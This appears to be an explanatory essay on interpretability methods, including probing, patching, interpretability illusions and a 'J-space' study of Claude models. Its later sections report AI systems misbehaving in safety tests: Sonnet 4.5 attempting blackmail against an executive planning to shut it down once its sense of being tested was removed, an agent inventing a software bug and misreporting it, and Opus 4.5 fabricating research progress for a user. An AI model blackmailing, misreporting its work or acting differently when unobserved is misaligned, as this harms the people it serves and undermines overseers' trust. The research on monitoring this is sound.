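Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, compared patterns of activity in two parts of the human visual system. The patterns carried information about an object's category both in retinotopic cortex, where neighbouring points represent neighbouring parts of the visual field, and in the lateral occipital cortex. But only the lateral occipital cortex showed a stronger pattern when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes. They concluded that the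 brain uses only some of these patterns to perform the task.

This is good evidence that the two patterns relate differently to behaviour, but it doesn't show that people could do the task without the retinotopic one. If the lateral occipital cortex computes its pattern from the retinotopic one and mistakes arise in that step, the retinotopic pattern will be equally strong on correct and incorrect trials even though every answer depends on it. The result in the lateral occipital cortex is also a correlation, and closer attention could improve both the pattern and the answers.

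Researchers can make the same comparison in a language model by checking whether a probe's signal is weaker when the model answers wrongly. When models compared numbers in mixed notation, probes identified the larger number far more often than the models did, so the signal must often have been intact when the answer was wrong.

### What a successful probe does establish

If a probe works on new data, the state carries the information in a form that an equally simple readout could extract, at least for inputs like those in the test. A linear probe's success makes the state a candidate for the representation that the model uses, because a transformer's layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. A failed probe does not show that the model lacks the information, which may be in a more complicated form or spread over several tokens.

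To find out which quantity a state carries, a researcher needs data in which the candidates disagree.

| Candidates | Data in which they coincide | Data that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| surface reflectance or light reaching the eye | all surfaces under one lamp | every surface under several lamps |
| a number's size or its number of digits | numbers from 1 to 1,000 | numbers of equal length, such as 100 to 999 |
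| truth or likely wording | familiar facts and absurd falsehoods | unlikely truths and plausible falsehoods |
| part of speech or word identity | words that always have the same tag | words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb |

The test data must include cases that separate the candidates, and including them in the training data also helps keep the probe from relying on the wrong one. But no data set can distinguish two states that carry the same quantity equally clearly. If layer 20 holds an exact copy of a state at layer 5, the two match on every input, and probes will score the same on both. To find out which one the model's answer depends on, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone.

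## Can interventions show which representation the model uses?

Researchers use four main kinds of intervention to find out which state a model's answer depends on.

| Method | What the researcher replaces | What stays fixed | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ablation | a component's output or a direction, with zero or a value from other inputs | the input and all earlier states | the model loses an ability |
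| activation patching | a state, with its value from a chosen source input | the input and all earlier states | the output moves to the source's answer |
| path patching | a state, but only as one later component receives it | what every other component receives | the output moves to the source's answer |
| learned alignment search | a part of a state, found by training | the rest of that state | the output matches a proposed algorithm |

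Path patching takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a source input and stores the state of a component, a. They then run it on a base input and store the state of every component. Finally, they run the base input again but give one later component, b, the source value of a, while every other component receives a's base value. If the output moves towards the source's answer, the effect passed from a through b.

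Ablation and ordinary patching measure the total effect of a change, because every later component can respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the direct effect, which researchers measure by holding all the other components at their original values.

### A chain, two copies and a backup

Suppose three circuits each receive an input of 1 and have two internal states, a and b. The first circuit is a chain, where a copies the input, b copies a, and the output is b. In the second, a and b each copy the input, and the output is the larger of the two. The third is a simple example of self-repair from McGrath and colleagues. Its state a copies the input, while b stays at 0 unless a has the wrong value, in which case b copies the input. The output is a + b.

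All three circuits normally output 1. The table gives their outputs when a researcher sets one or both states to 0.

| Circuit | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Remove a, hold b at its normal value | Remove b, hold a at its normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| two copies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either state, a or b, eliminates the chain's output, so ablation shows that the output depends on both. If we hold b at 1, removing a doesn't change the output, so a affects it only through b.

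With two copies, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that neither matters. The backup circuit gives the same results in the first three columns. But when the researcher holds b at its normal value of 0, removing a abolishes the output, so only a was contributing in the normal run. (A brain lesion is also an ablation, so lesion evidence in people has the same limits.)

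The effect of a patch also depends on the value patched in. With two copies, patching 0 into `a` leaves the output at 1, but patching in 3 raises it to 3.

If the residual stream carries a direction unchanged from layer 5 to layer 20, interventions can test which layers use it. Changing the direction at layer 5 and restoring it at layer 20 tests the layers in between. Changing it only at layer 20 tests the later layers. The researcher must restore only that direction, because restoring the whole state at every token always brings back the original output, regardless of what the layers in between did.

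Dumas and colleagues patched Llama 2 7B at different layers to find where it stops using the state at a word it has to translate. The prompt asked for "lemon" in Chinese. They replaced the state at "lemon" with the state at "book" from another prompt, at a given layer and all later ones. The model produced "book" in Chinese if the replacement started by layer 15, but "lemon" if it started later, apparently because the last token's state already contained the concept by then. A probe might still find "lemon" at the original word in layer 25, but that state would no longer affect the answer.

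### When later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that a real language model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, can behave somewhat like the backup circuit. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues measured how removing a layer changed the score that the model gave its preferred next token. Removing a layer should lower the score by at least as much as that layer directly adds to it, and by more if later layers depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute more. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

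In the middle layers, such changes made up for about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that had added 10 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 3.

Late MLPs often lower the score of the model's preferred token, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer stopped supporting that token. This weaker suppression, rather than a second source of the answer, accounted for some of the compensation, and for almost all of it at layer 23.

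The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout can't explain the effect. But the study covers one model and one kind of task, and it treats whole layers as units, so it doesn't show that the later layers hold a second representation of the fact. Later papers on how layers make up for or correct one another include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

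### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in a model's layers, and tested whether those layers were the best place to change the facts. The success of an edit to a layer's weights was essentially unrelated to whether tracing had located the fact there. This held across several models, datasets, and methods of tracing and editing. Two well-known editing methods work well on layers 4 to 9, although tracing often locates the fact in other layers.

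Tracing may still give the right location. It finds which states carry the fact in a normal run, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can produce a different answer. In the chain, a researcher can change the output by overwriting b even if the information first enters at a. An edit can also work by adding a route that the model didn't use before.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

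Patching a single direction can add such a route too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* of a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

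Take a base input of 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines the first two units equally,

v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

The two states differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v, or (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer even though the third unit is still 1. The patch activated the dormant unit because the two states differ in the disconnected one.

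Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence named two people, such as Mary and John, and then said that John gave something to someone. The model had to supply the other name, "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in later layers read it. The same research found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8.

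Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream so that patching either one would change the model's choice of name. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means the average preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| Patched state in layer 8 | Preference removed | Answers switched |
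|---|---|---|
| whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when they left out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, so they consider it a faithful representation of name position.

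### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They attribute the cases Makelov et al. describe to the way networks spread information over many units. A direction can be a good representation even if later weights ignore part of it, because the states that inputs produce can also have parts that those weights ignore.

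They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), and calculate that patching what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as the formula for patching a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5. The supposedly illusory direction v also gives 5 after the same steps. The toy network therefore doesn't show that the test rejects good directions, but the test doesn't detect the bad one there either. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange their roles.

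The two groups also disagree about what counts as success in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that switches only 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the model's preference for the correct name. The model's usual odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of that name. Removing 46.7% of the preference, measured in log odds, would reduce them to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the answer stays the same.

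Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained to produce. Researchers should train each direction on many examples and test it on others.

The groups' measurements agree closely on the experiment with names. Wu and colleagues switched 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the MLP. The groups mainly disagree about whether a direction that can control an answer counts as a representation when the model's normal run doesn't depend on it. The effect of patching the whole MLP is good evidence that the learned direction is not the representation the model uses.

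### A part with more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally why patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

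In a two-dimensional example, the source state minus the base state is (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, while patching only the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. Patching the bisecting direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state because it also raises the second coordinate, which is the same in both states.

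If the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state has no effect. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two axes still raises the output by 0.5, because this activates the dormant pathway.

An alignment search trained to make the source input's answer as likely as possible will favour directions that move the answer further than switching the inputs does. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete a movie review with a positive or negative word. Patching the whole state just before the output has exactly the same effect as switching the reviews, but patching only a learned direction in that state moved the answer three times as far. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of switching inputs. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess effect just before the output.

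By this standard, even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream has some excess effect, since intervening on it removed 140.7% of the preference, while intervening on the whole state removed 123.6%. It may still be the right direction, but the extra 17 points are not evidence that it is.

Whole-state patching can also miss a state that the model uses. If two parts of a component have effects that cancel out, patching the whole component doesn't change the output. The output also stays the same when a researcher patches a lower value into one of two copies read by max(a, b).

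### How flexible can the search be?

A learned alignment search starts from a proposed algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as a card's reflectance. The researcher chooses a layer and trains a reversible map that rewrites the layer's state as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They take those numbers from a source input and the rest from the base input, convert the list back into a state, and run the rest of the model. Training rewards outputs that match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new cases in which the two outputs match.

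The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. Suppose the first stage of the grey-card system holds the light L and the illumination I, and the second stage computes reflectance as L / I. A reversible map can turn (L, I) into (L / I, I). The 0.8 card in dim light has the state (40, 50), which becomes (0.8, 50). The 0.4 card in bright light has the state (40, 100), which becomes (0.4, 100). If we copy the first number from the dim case to the bright one, we get (0.8, 100), which converts back to (80, 100). The system then answers "light", as it would if someone had replaced the 0.4 card with the 0.8 card.

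Because the map itself would do the division, the score would be perfect and the search would place reflectance in the first stage, although the system computes it only in the second.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted maps can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. The proof has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
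- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some state can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network already solves the task.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to align a simple algorithm for the task with names to untrained Pythia language models with random weights. The maps reached 100% accuracy at every model size, although these models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

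Restricting the search to linear maps therefore makes a high score more informative, but it assumes that the model represents the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a variable of this kind. A linear search can still find the dormant-pathway directions, because they are also linear.

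### Several explanations for one small network

Even with simple maps, there may be more than one best explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave the right answers when they removed everything else. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit in terms of logic gates. They then used interchange interventions to try to align two different algorithms with the network, and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

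The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions.

These results depend on the assumptions that every intermediate variable is a logic gate with two values and that an explanation only needs to pass the chosen test. The numbers may not apply to language models, because the networks tested are tiny and a language model performs many tasks at once. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

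Some of this variety may reflect real redundancy. In the circuit with two copies, three parts pass the same test (a alone, b alone, and both together), because the test checks whether a part is enough to produce the answer, not whether it contributes in the intact network. But redundancy is a less obvious explanation for the mappings to two different algorithms, which had already passed a causal test. Perfect interchange accuracy shows that an explanation is compatible with a set of interventions, but other explanations may be equally compatible.

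### Which tests together would be convincing?

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model compares two numbers using a magnitude direction at layer 12, and that it also has a digit code and possibly a copy of the magnitude at layer 20. The following results together would support the claim.

| Test | Supporting result | Alternative it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| patch the direction between new inputs on which magnitude and digits disagree | the answer follows magnitude | the direction carries the digit code |
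| patch the whole layer-12 state at the same tokens | the answer moves at least as far | the patch opened a dormant pathway |
| remove the direction | comparisons get worse, more than after removing a random direction | the model doesn't need the direction |
| change the direction at layer 12 but restore it at layer 20 | the answer still changes | only later layers read it |
| repeat the search on an untrained model | the search fails | the search does the computation itself |
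| make the same changes during an unrelated task | that task is unaffected | the intervention causes general damage |

If removing the direction changes nothing, the model may have a copy that can replace it. To check, the researcher should remove both, and then remove only the original while holding the copy at its normal value. If comparisons fail only when both are missing, the model has two representations that can each support the task. If they also fail when the copy is held at its normal value, the model normally relies on the original, and the copy takes over only when the original is missing.

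## What would make one representation the right one?

Interventions can show which state a model relies on for a task, but researchers can still disagree about what that state represents and whether it counts as *the* representation of a concept in that model. Philosophers faced the problem of what a state represents long before neural networks, when they tried to explain how a purely physical state could be about anything.

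### Information, use and selection

The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. A researcher can measure that information without knowing how the rest of the system works, but this view makes it hard to explain how a state could misrepresent anything. In their online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth and Petersen discuss someone who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If horses produce the same state as cows seen at night, that state carries the information "horse, or cow at night". On the information view, that is also what the state represents, so the person hasn't made a mistake.

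On the use view, a state represents what later processing uses it for. If the person goes to fetch a saddle, they are treating the cow as a horse, and they are wrong. The use view also excludes information that later processing doesn't use, like the tense information that persisted in networks whose task didn't need it. But a state can have several uses, and the same use can be described in different ways. For example, we could also say that the person fetches a saddle for anything horse-shaped.

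Petersen explains a third position, the selection view, on which a state represents what it was selected to track. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart that stops still has that function, so we can say it has malfunctioned. Similarly, if training strengthened a state in a network because it tracked horses, the state's response to a cow is a malfunction. To find out what the state represents, a researcher would have to study the training as well as the finished network. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think this account is right, but he points out that it can at least explain error, which correlations alone can't.

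Readers of the dialogue raised two good objections. First, if nobody's ancestors ever met a cow at night, selection never favoured a representation that means "horse" over one that means "horse, or cow at night". Second, training acts on a whole network's output, so a single component may have no function of its own, and later layers may correct its mistakes.

One reader argues that bad predictions are enough to explain error, without any history of selection. Suppose the person expects a torch to reveal either brown fur or black and white patches, with equal probability. Then their concept may be "horse, or cow at night". But if they confidently expect a horse and the torch reveals a cow, they were wrong. This is a version of the use view in which the relevant use is prediction. It works well for people, but it doesn't apply to a state that the system never uses for prediction.

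### What do the three stages of the card system represent?

In practice, scientists combine several kinds of evidence. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort this evidence into four kinds. They offer the scheme as a description of how neuroscientists work, not as a theory of what a representation is. Let s be the feature of interest, r the internal state and n some other feature. H(s) is the uncertainty about s, measured in bits, and I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces it. Then

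sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s),

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r),

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s),

where "| s" means that s is already known. Sensitivity measures how well we can infer the feature from the state, and specificity how well we can infer the state from the feature. Invariance measures how little the other feature affects the state once we know s. The fourth kind of evidence, functionality, is causal: it concerns whether later processing uses the information.

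We can calculate these for the grey-card system if all eight combinations of its four cards and two lamps are equally likely. The reflectance R has four equally likely values, so H(R) is 2 bits. The light L has six possible values, two of which occur twice as often as the others, so H(L) is 2.5 bits. Once we know the card, L has two equally likely values, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The shared information is therefore 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits. For reflectance, stage 1 has a sensitivity of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and a specificity of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second.

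| State | Light reaching the eye | Reflectance | "Light" or "dark" surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| stage 1 | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.3 |
| stage 2 | 0.6, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| stage 3 | 0.3, 0.75 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each stage perfectly matches a different feature. Stage 1 also has an invariance of 0 when the feature is reflectance, because the lamp accounts for all the variation for a given card. But with only one lamp, these measures couldn't separate stages 1 and 2 any better than probe scores could.

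The three views agree as long as the system works normally under varied lighting. The system uses each stage for the feature which that stage matches in the table. If the system learned to sort cards under many lamps, training also favoured a second stage that tracks reflectance.

The views conflict when the system makes an error. Suppose its estimate of the lamp is stuck at 100 when the lamp is at 50. The 0.8 card sends 40 units of light to the eye, so stage 2 holds 40 / 100 = 0.4, and the system answers "dark".

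| View | What the 0.4 in stage 2 represents | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| information | the light reaching the eye, divided by 100 | no |
| use | a reflectance of 0.4, because the system sorts the card by it | yes |
| selection, if it learned under many lamps | a reflectance of 0.4 | yes |
| selection, if it learned under one lamp | light or reflectance, since training favoured neither | undecided |

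If the system also used stage 2 to predict how much light the card would send under a lamp of 100, it would predict 40 units instead of the correct 80. On the prediction account, the 0.4 would then be an error too. A defender of the information view could reply that the estimate rarely sticks, so across all situations the state mostly carries information about reflectance. But then the content of the state depends on which situations we count.

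In a finished model, researchers can directly test what information a representation carries and whether the model uses it. The selection view adds a standard of correctness, but researchers can often take that standard from the task instead. If people want the system to sort cards by surface, "dark" is the wrong answer for the 0.8 card, regardless of how the system came to give it.

### Is "the model's concept" always relative to a task?

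The card system supports the idea that a representation of a card's lightness is the right one only for a given task and readout. A camera that sets its exposure needs stage 1, a painter who wants to match the card needs stage 2, and someone sorting cards into two piles needs only stage 3. Much of the evidence on colour, number and truth also fits this idea.

But one state could still be privileged if many different processes draw on it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) responds to a study of this possibility. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, explains why we might expect such states. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" before it is clear whether the sport will be relevant. Many later processes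 might use that fact, and many other names could lead to it, so it is efficient for them all to share one direction for "basketball". If only one circuit ever produces a concept and only one other circuit reads it, a shared direction is unnecessary. On this argument, privilege depends on how widely a model uses a concept, so some concepts may have a privileged representation and others may not.

### A shared workspace in a language model

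The study takes its name from global workspace theory, a proposal about the brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and mostly separately, but at any moment a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that they can all read. People can report this information and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started with the states that a model could put into words. For each layer l, they computed

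J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l).

This matrix, J, describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer l affects the stream at the last layer, at the same token or any later one. It is averaged over a thousand texts, which removes effects that occur only in particular contexts. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final states into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a state along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

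The main test swapped two concepts. If a state has a value of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the swap makes these 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything else alone (the calculation also allows for directions that aren't perpendicular). Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. After the swap it answered 6, although neither animal was named in the text. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps made Sonnet 4.5 give the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time.

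Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This counts against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it partly overlaps with the direction for "8".

To test whether the J-space is privileged, the researchers used another method to derive a direction for each hidden concept from the model's average states on texts that implied it. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held 10–15% of its variance, and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the outside part changed it on 28%. When the researchers kept the concept's J-space values at their normal levels, swapping the outside part changed only 6% of answers, so most of that part's effect had passed through the J-space.

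This is strong evidence that these answers depend on a small part of the model's representation of the concept. The swap changed the result of a further step, which is more surprising than if the model had only said the swapped word, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words.

The most direct test of a shared representation applied one swap to many questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) ranked the right new answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or the code it uses for them may not match the directions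 for number words. Either is plausible, since researchers have found many codes for number in other models.

The model's weights also suggest sharing. In the middle of the network, the next MLP layer amplified J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but it amplified directions written by single neurons hardly more than random ones. The researchers also found that 1% of the attention heads in the layers they studied pass J-space content between tokens. When they removed these heads, the rate at which the model could report a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. Removing random heads did not reduce it.

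### One passage, two representations of its language

Other experiments show the limits of this privilege. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while it read the accompanying question. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish. It could also tell when the passage switched to French partway through. The "Spanish" direction was active in all these tasks, and the results were similar for eight passages.

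The model must therefore have other information about the language, which is enough for writing and for noticing a change. In a similar experiment, the model could break lines of text at the right width with no sign of the character count in the J-space. When asked for the count, it did represent the number there, and swapping that number for another changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where it broke lines.

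Both conclusions are therefore partly right. The J-space seems to hold a privileged representation of the language for tasks that involve naming it or reasoning from it, but we can't call this the model's only one, because writing in Spanish depends on something else. A representation can be privileged for one family of tasks and irrelevant to another. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as the difference between flexible and automatic processing, but acknowledge that they can't yet predict which kind a new task will need.

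The method has other limits. It finds only concepts that have a single-token name, some of its readouts make no sense, and it reveals little in the first third of the network. It shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together. Nanda reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, so the effect is not confined to Claude, but he is less convinced by some of the detailed claims about the structure of the space. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, see close parallels but point out that a language model largely lacks the recurrent activity that keeps information active in the brain.

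### Monitoring, editing and reporting

Which representation a researcher should look for also depends on how they plan to use it. A monitor, which watches a model for signs of harmful behaviour, needs the representation that drives the model's actions. When the card system's estimate of the lamp gets stuck, a monitor that used the card's true reflectance of 0.8 would wrongly predict "light". The monitor has to read the system's mistaken value of 0.4 to predict what the system will do.

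In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. The J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words, along with related directions, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. A representation with this effect matters for monitoring. However, Nanda notes that the intervention may work partly by preventing the model from writing certain words, which changes how it continues. A monitor that reads only the J-space could also miss a harmful habit that has become automatic, just as it would miss the character count that guides line breaks.

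An edit has a different aim. If a researcher wants a model to treat a fact as changed, the change should reach every process that uses the fact. In the card system, changing stage 3 alters only the verdict. Changing stage 2 alters the verdict and anything else that depends on reflectance, such as a prediction about another lamp. The swap from Spanish to French would be a poor edit by this standard, because the model's answers changed while its writing didn't. (A state that carries a fact may also be the wrong place to edit the weights, as earlier work on locating facts found.)

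Training can sometimes change a model's behavior in situations its examples didn't cover. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They then tested it without asking for reflections. In 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score of the model's reports about the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is full admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement, so some of it must have come about in another way.

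### Asking for the model's own estimate

A faithful report must be based on the model's own estimate of what is true. That estimate can be hard to pick out if the model also represents what a person would believe, because the two usually match. Alignment researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

For example, suppose we train a new readout, a reporter, on the card system to tell us whether a card's surface is light or dark. A person labels the training cards from a photograph that doesn't show the lamp, calling a card light when the light from it is above 50. All the training cards are under the lamp of 100. The reporter could learn to read stage 2 and answer "light" when reflectance is above 0.5. It could also learn to use stage 1 to predict what the person would say. Both methods fit every training example.

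The 0.8 card under the lamp of 50 reflects light of 40, so the person would call it dark, while stage 2 correctly holds 0.8. A reporter that reads stage 2 answers "light", and one that imitates the person answers "dark". Adding dimly lit cards to the training data makes matters worse if the same person labels them from photographs, because the person will wrongly call the 0.6 and 0.8 cards dark. Training will then penalise the reporter that reads the system's own estimate and reward the one that imitates the person.

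Better labels help where people can get them, for example by taking the cards out and measuring them under a known lamp. But we want a reporter mainly to learn things that people can't check. We would have to train it on questions we can answer and hope that it uses the same representation for the rest. Truth probes have a mixed record on new tasks, so this may not work.

The information view of representation can't separate the two reporters on the training cards. On the use view, we could test which state guides the system when it acts on the card itself, instead of predicting what a person will say about it. For a language model, the selection view may point to the wrong state. As Petersen notes, a model that writes something false may, by its own standards, be predicting the next token well. If training selected the model's states for predicting text, some of them may have the function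 of tracking what people write, whether or not it is true.

The J-space can sometimes reveal an assessment that a model leaves out of its answer. In one test, Opus 4.5 received made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them and told the user about research progress it had invented. While it was reading the results, its J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection" (an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads). These words suggest that the model had recognised the results as false, though it didn't say so in its answer.

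But the J-space readout is a list of active words, not a report of how the model connects them. "Fake" could mean that the model judges the results to be fake, expects the user to think they are, or is considering whether they are. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how the model connects "fake" to the search results and to the person who might believe them.
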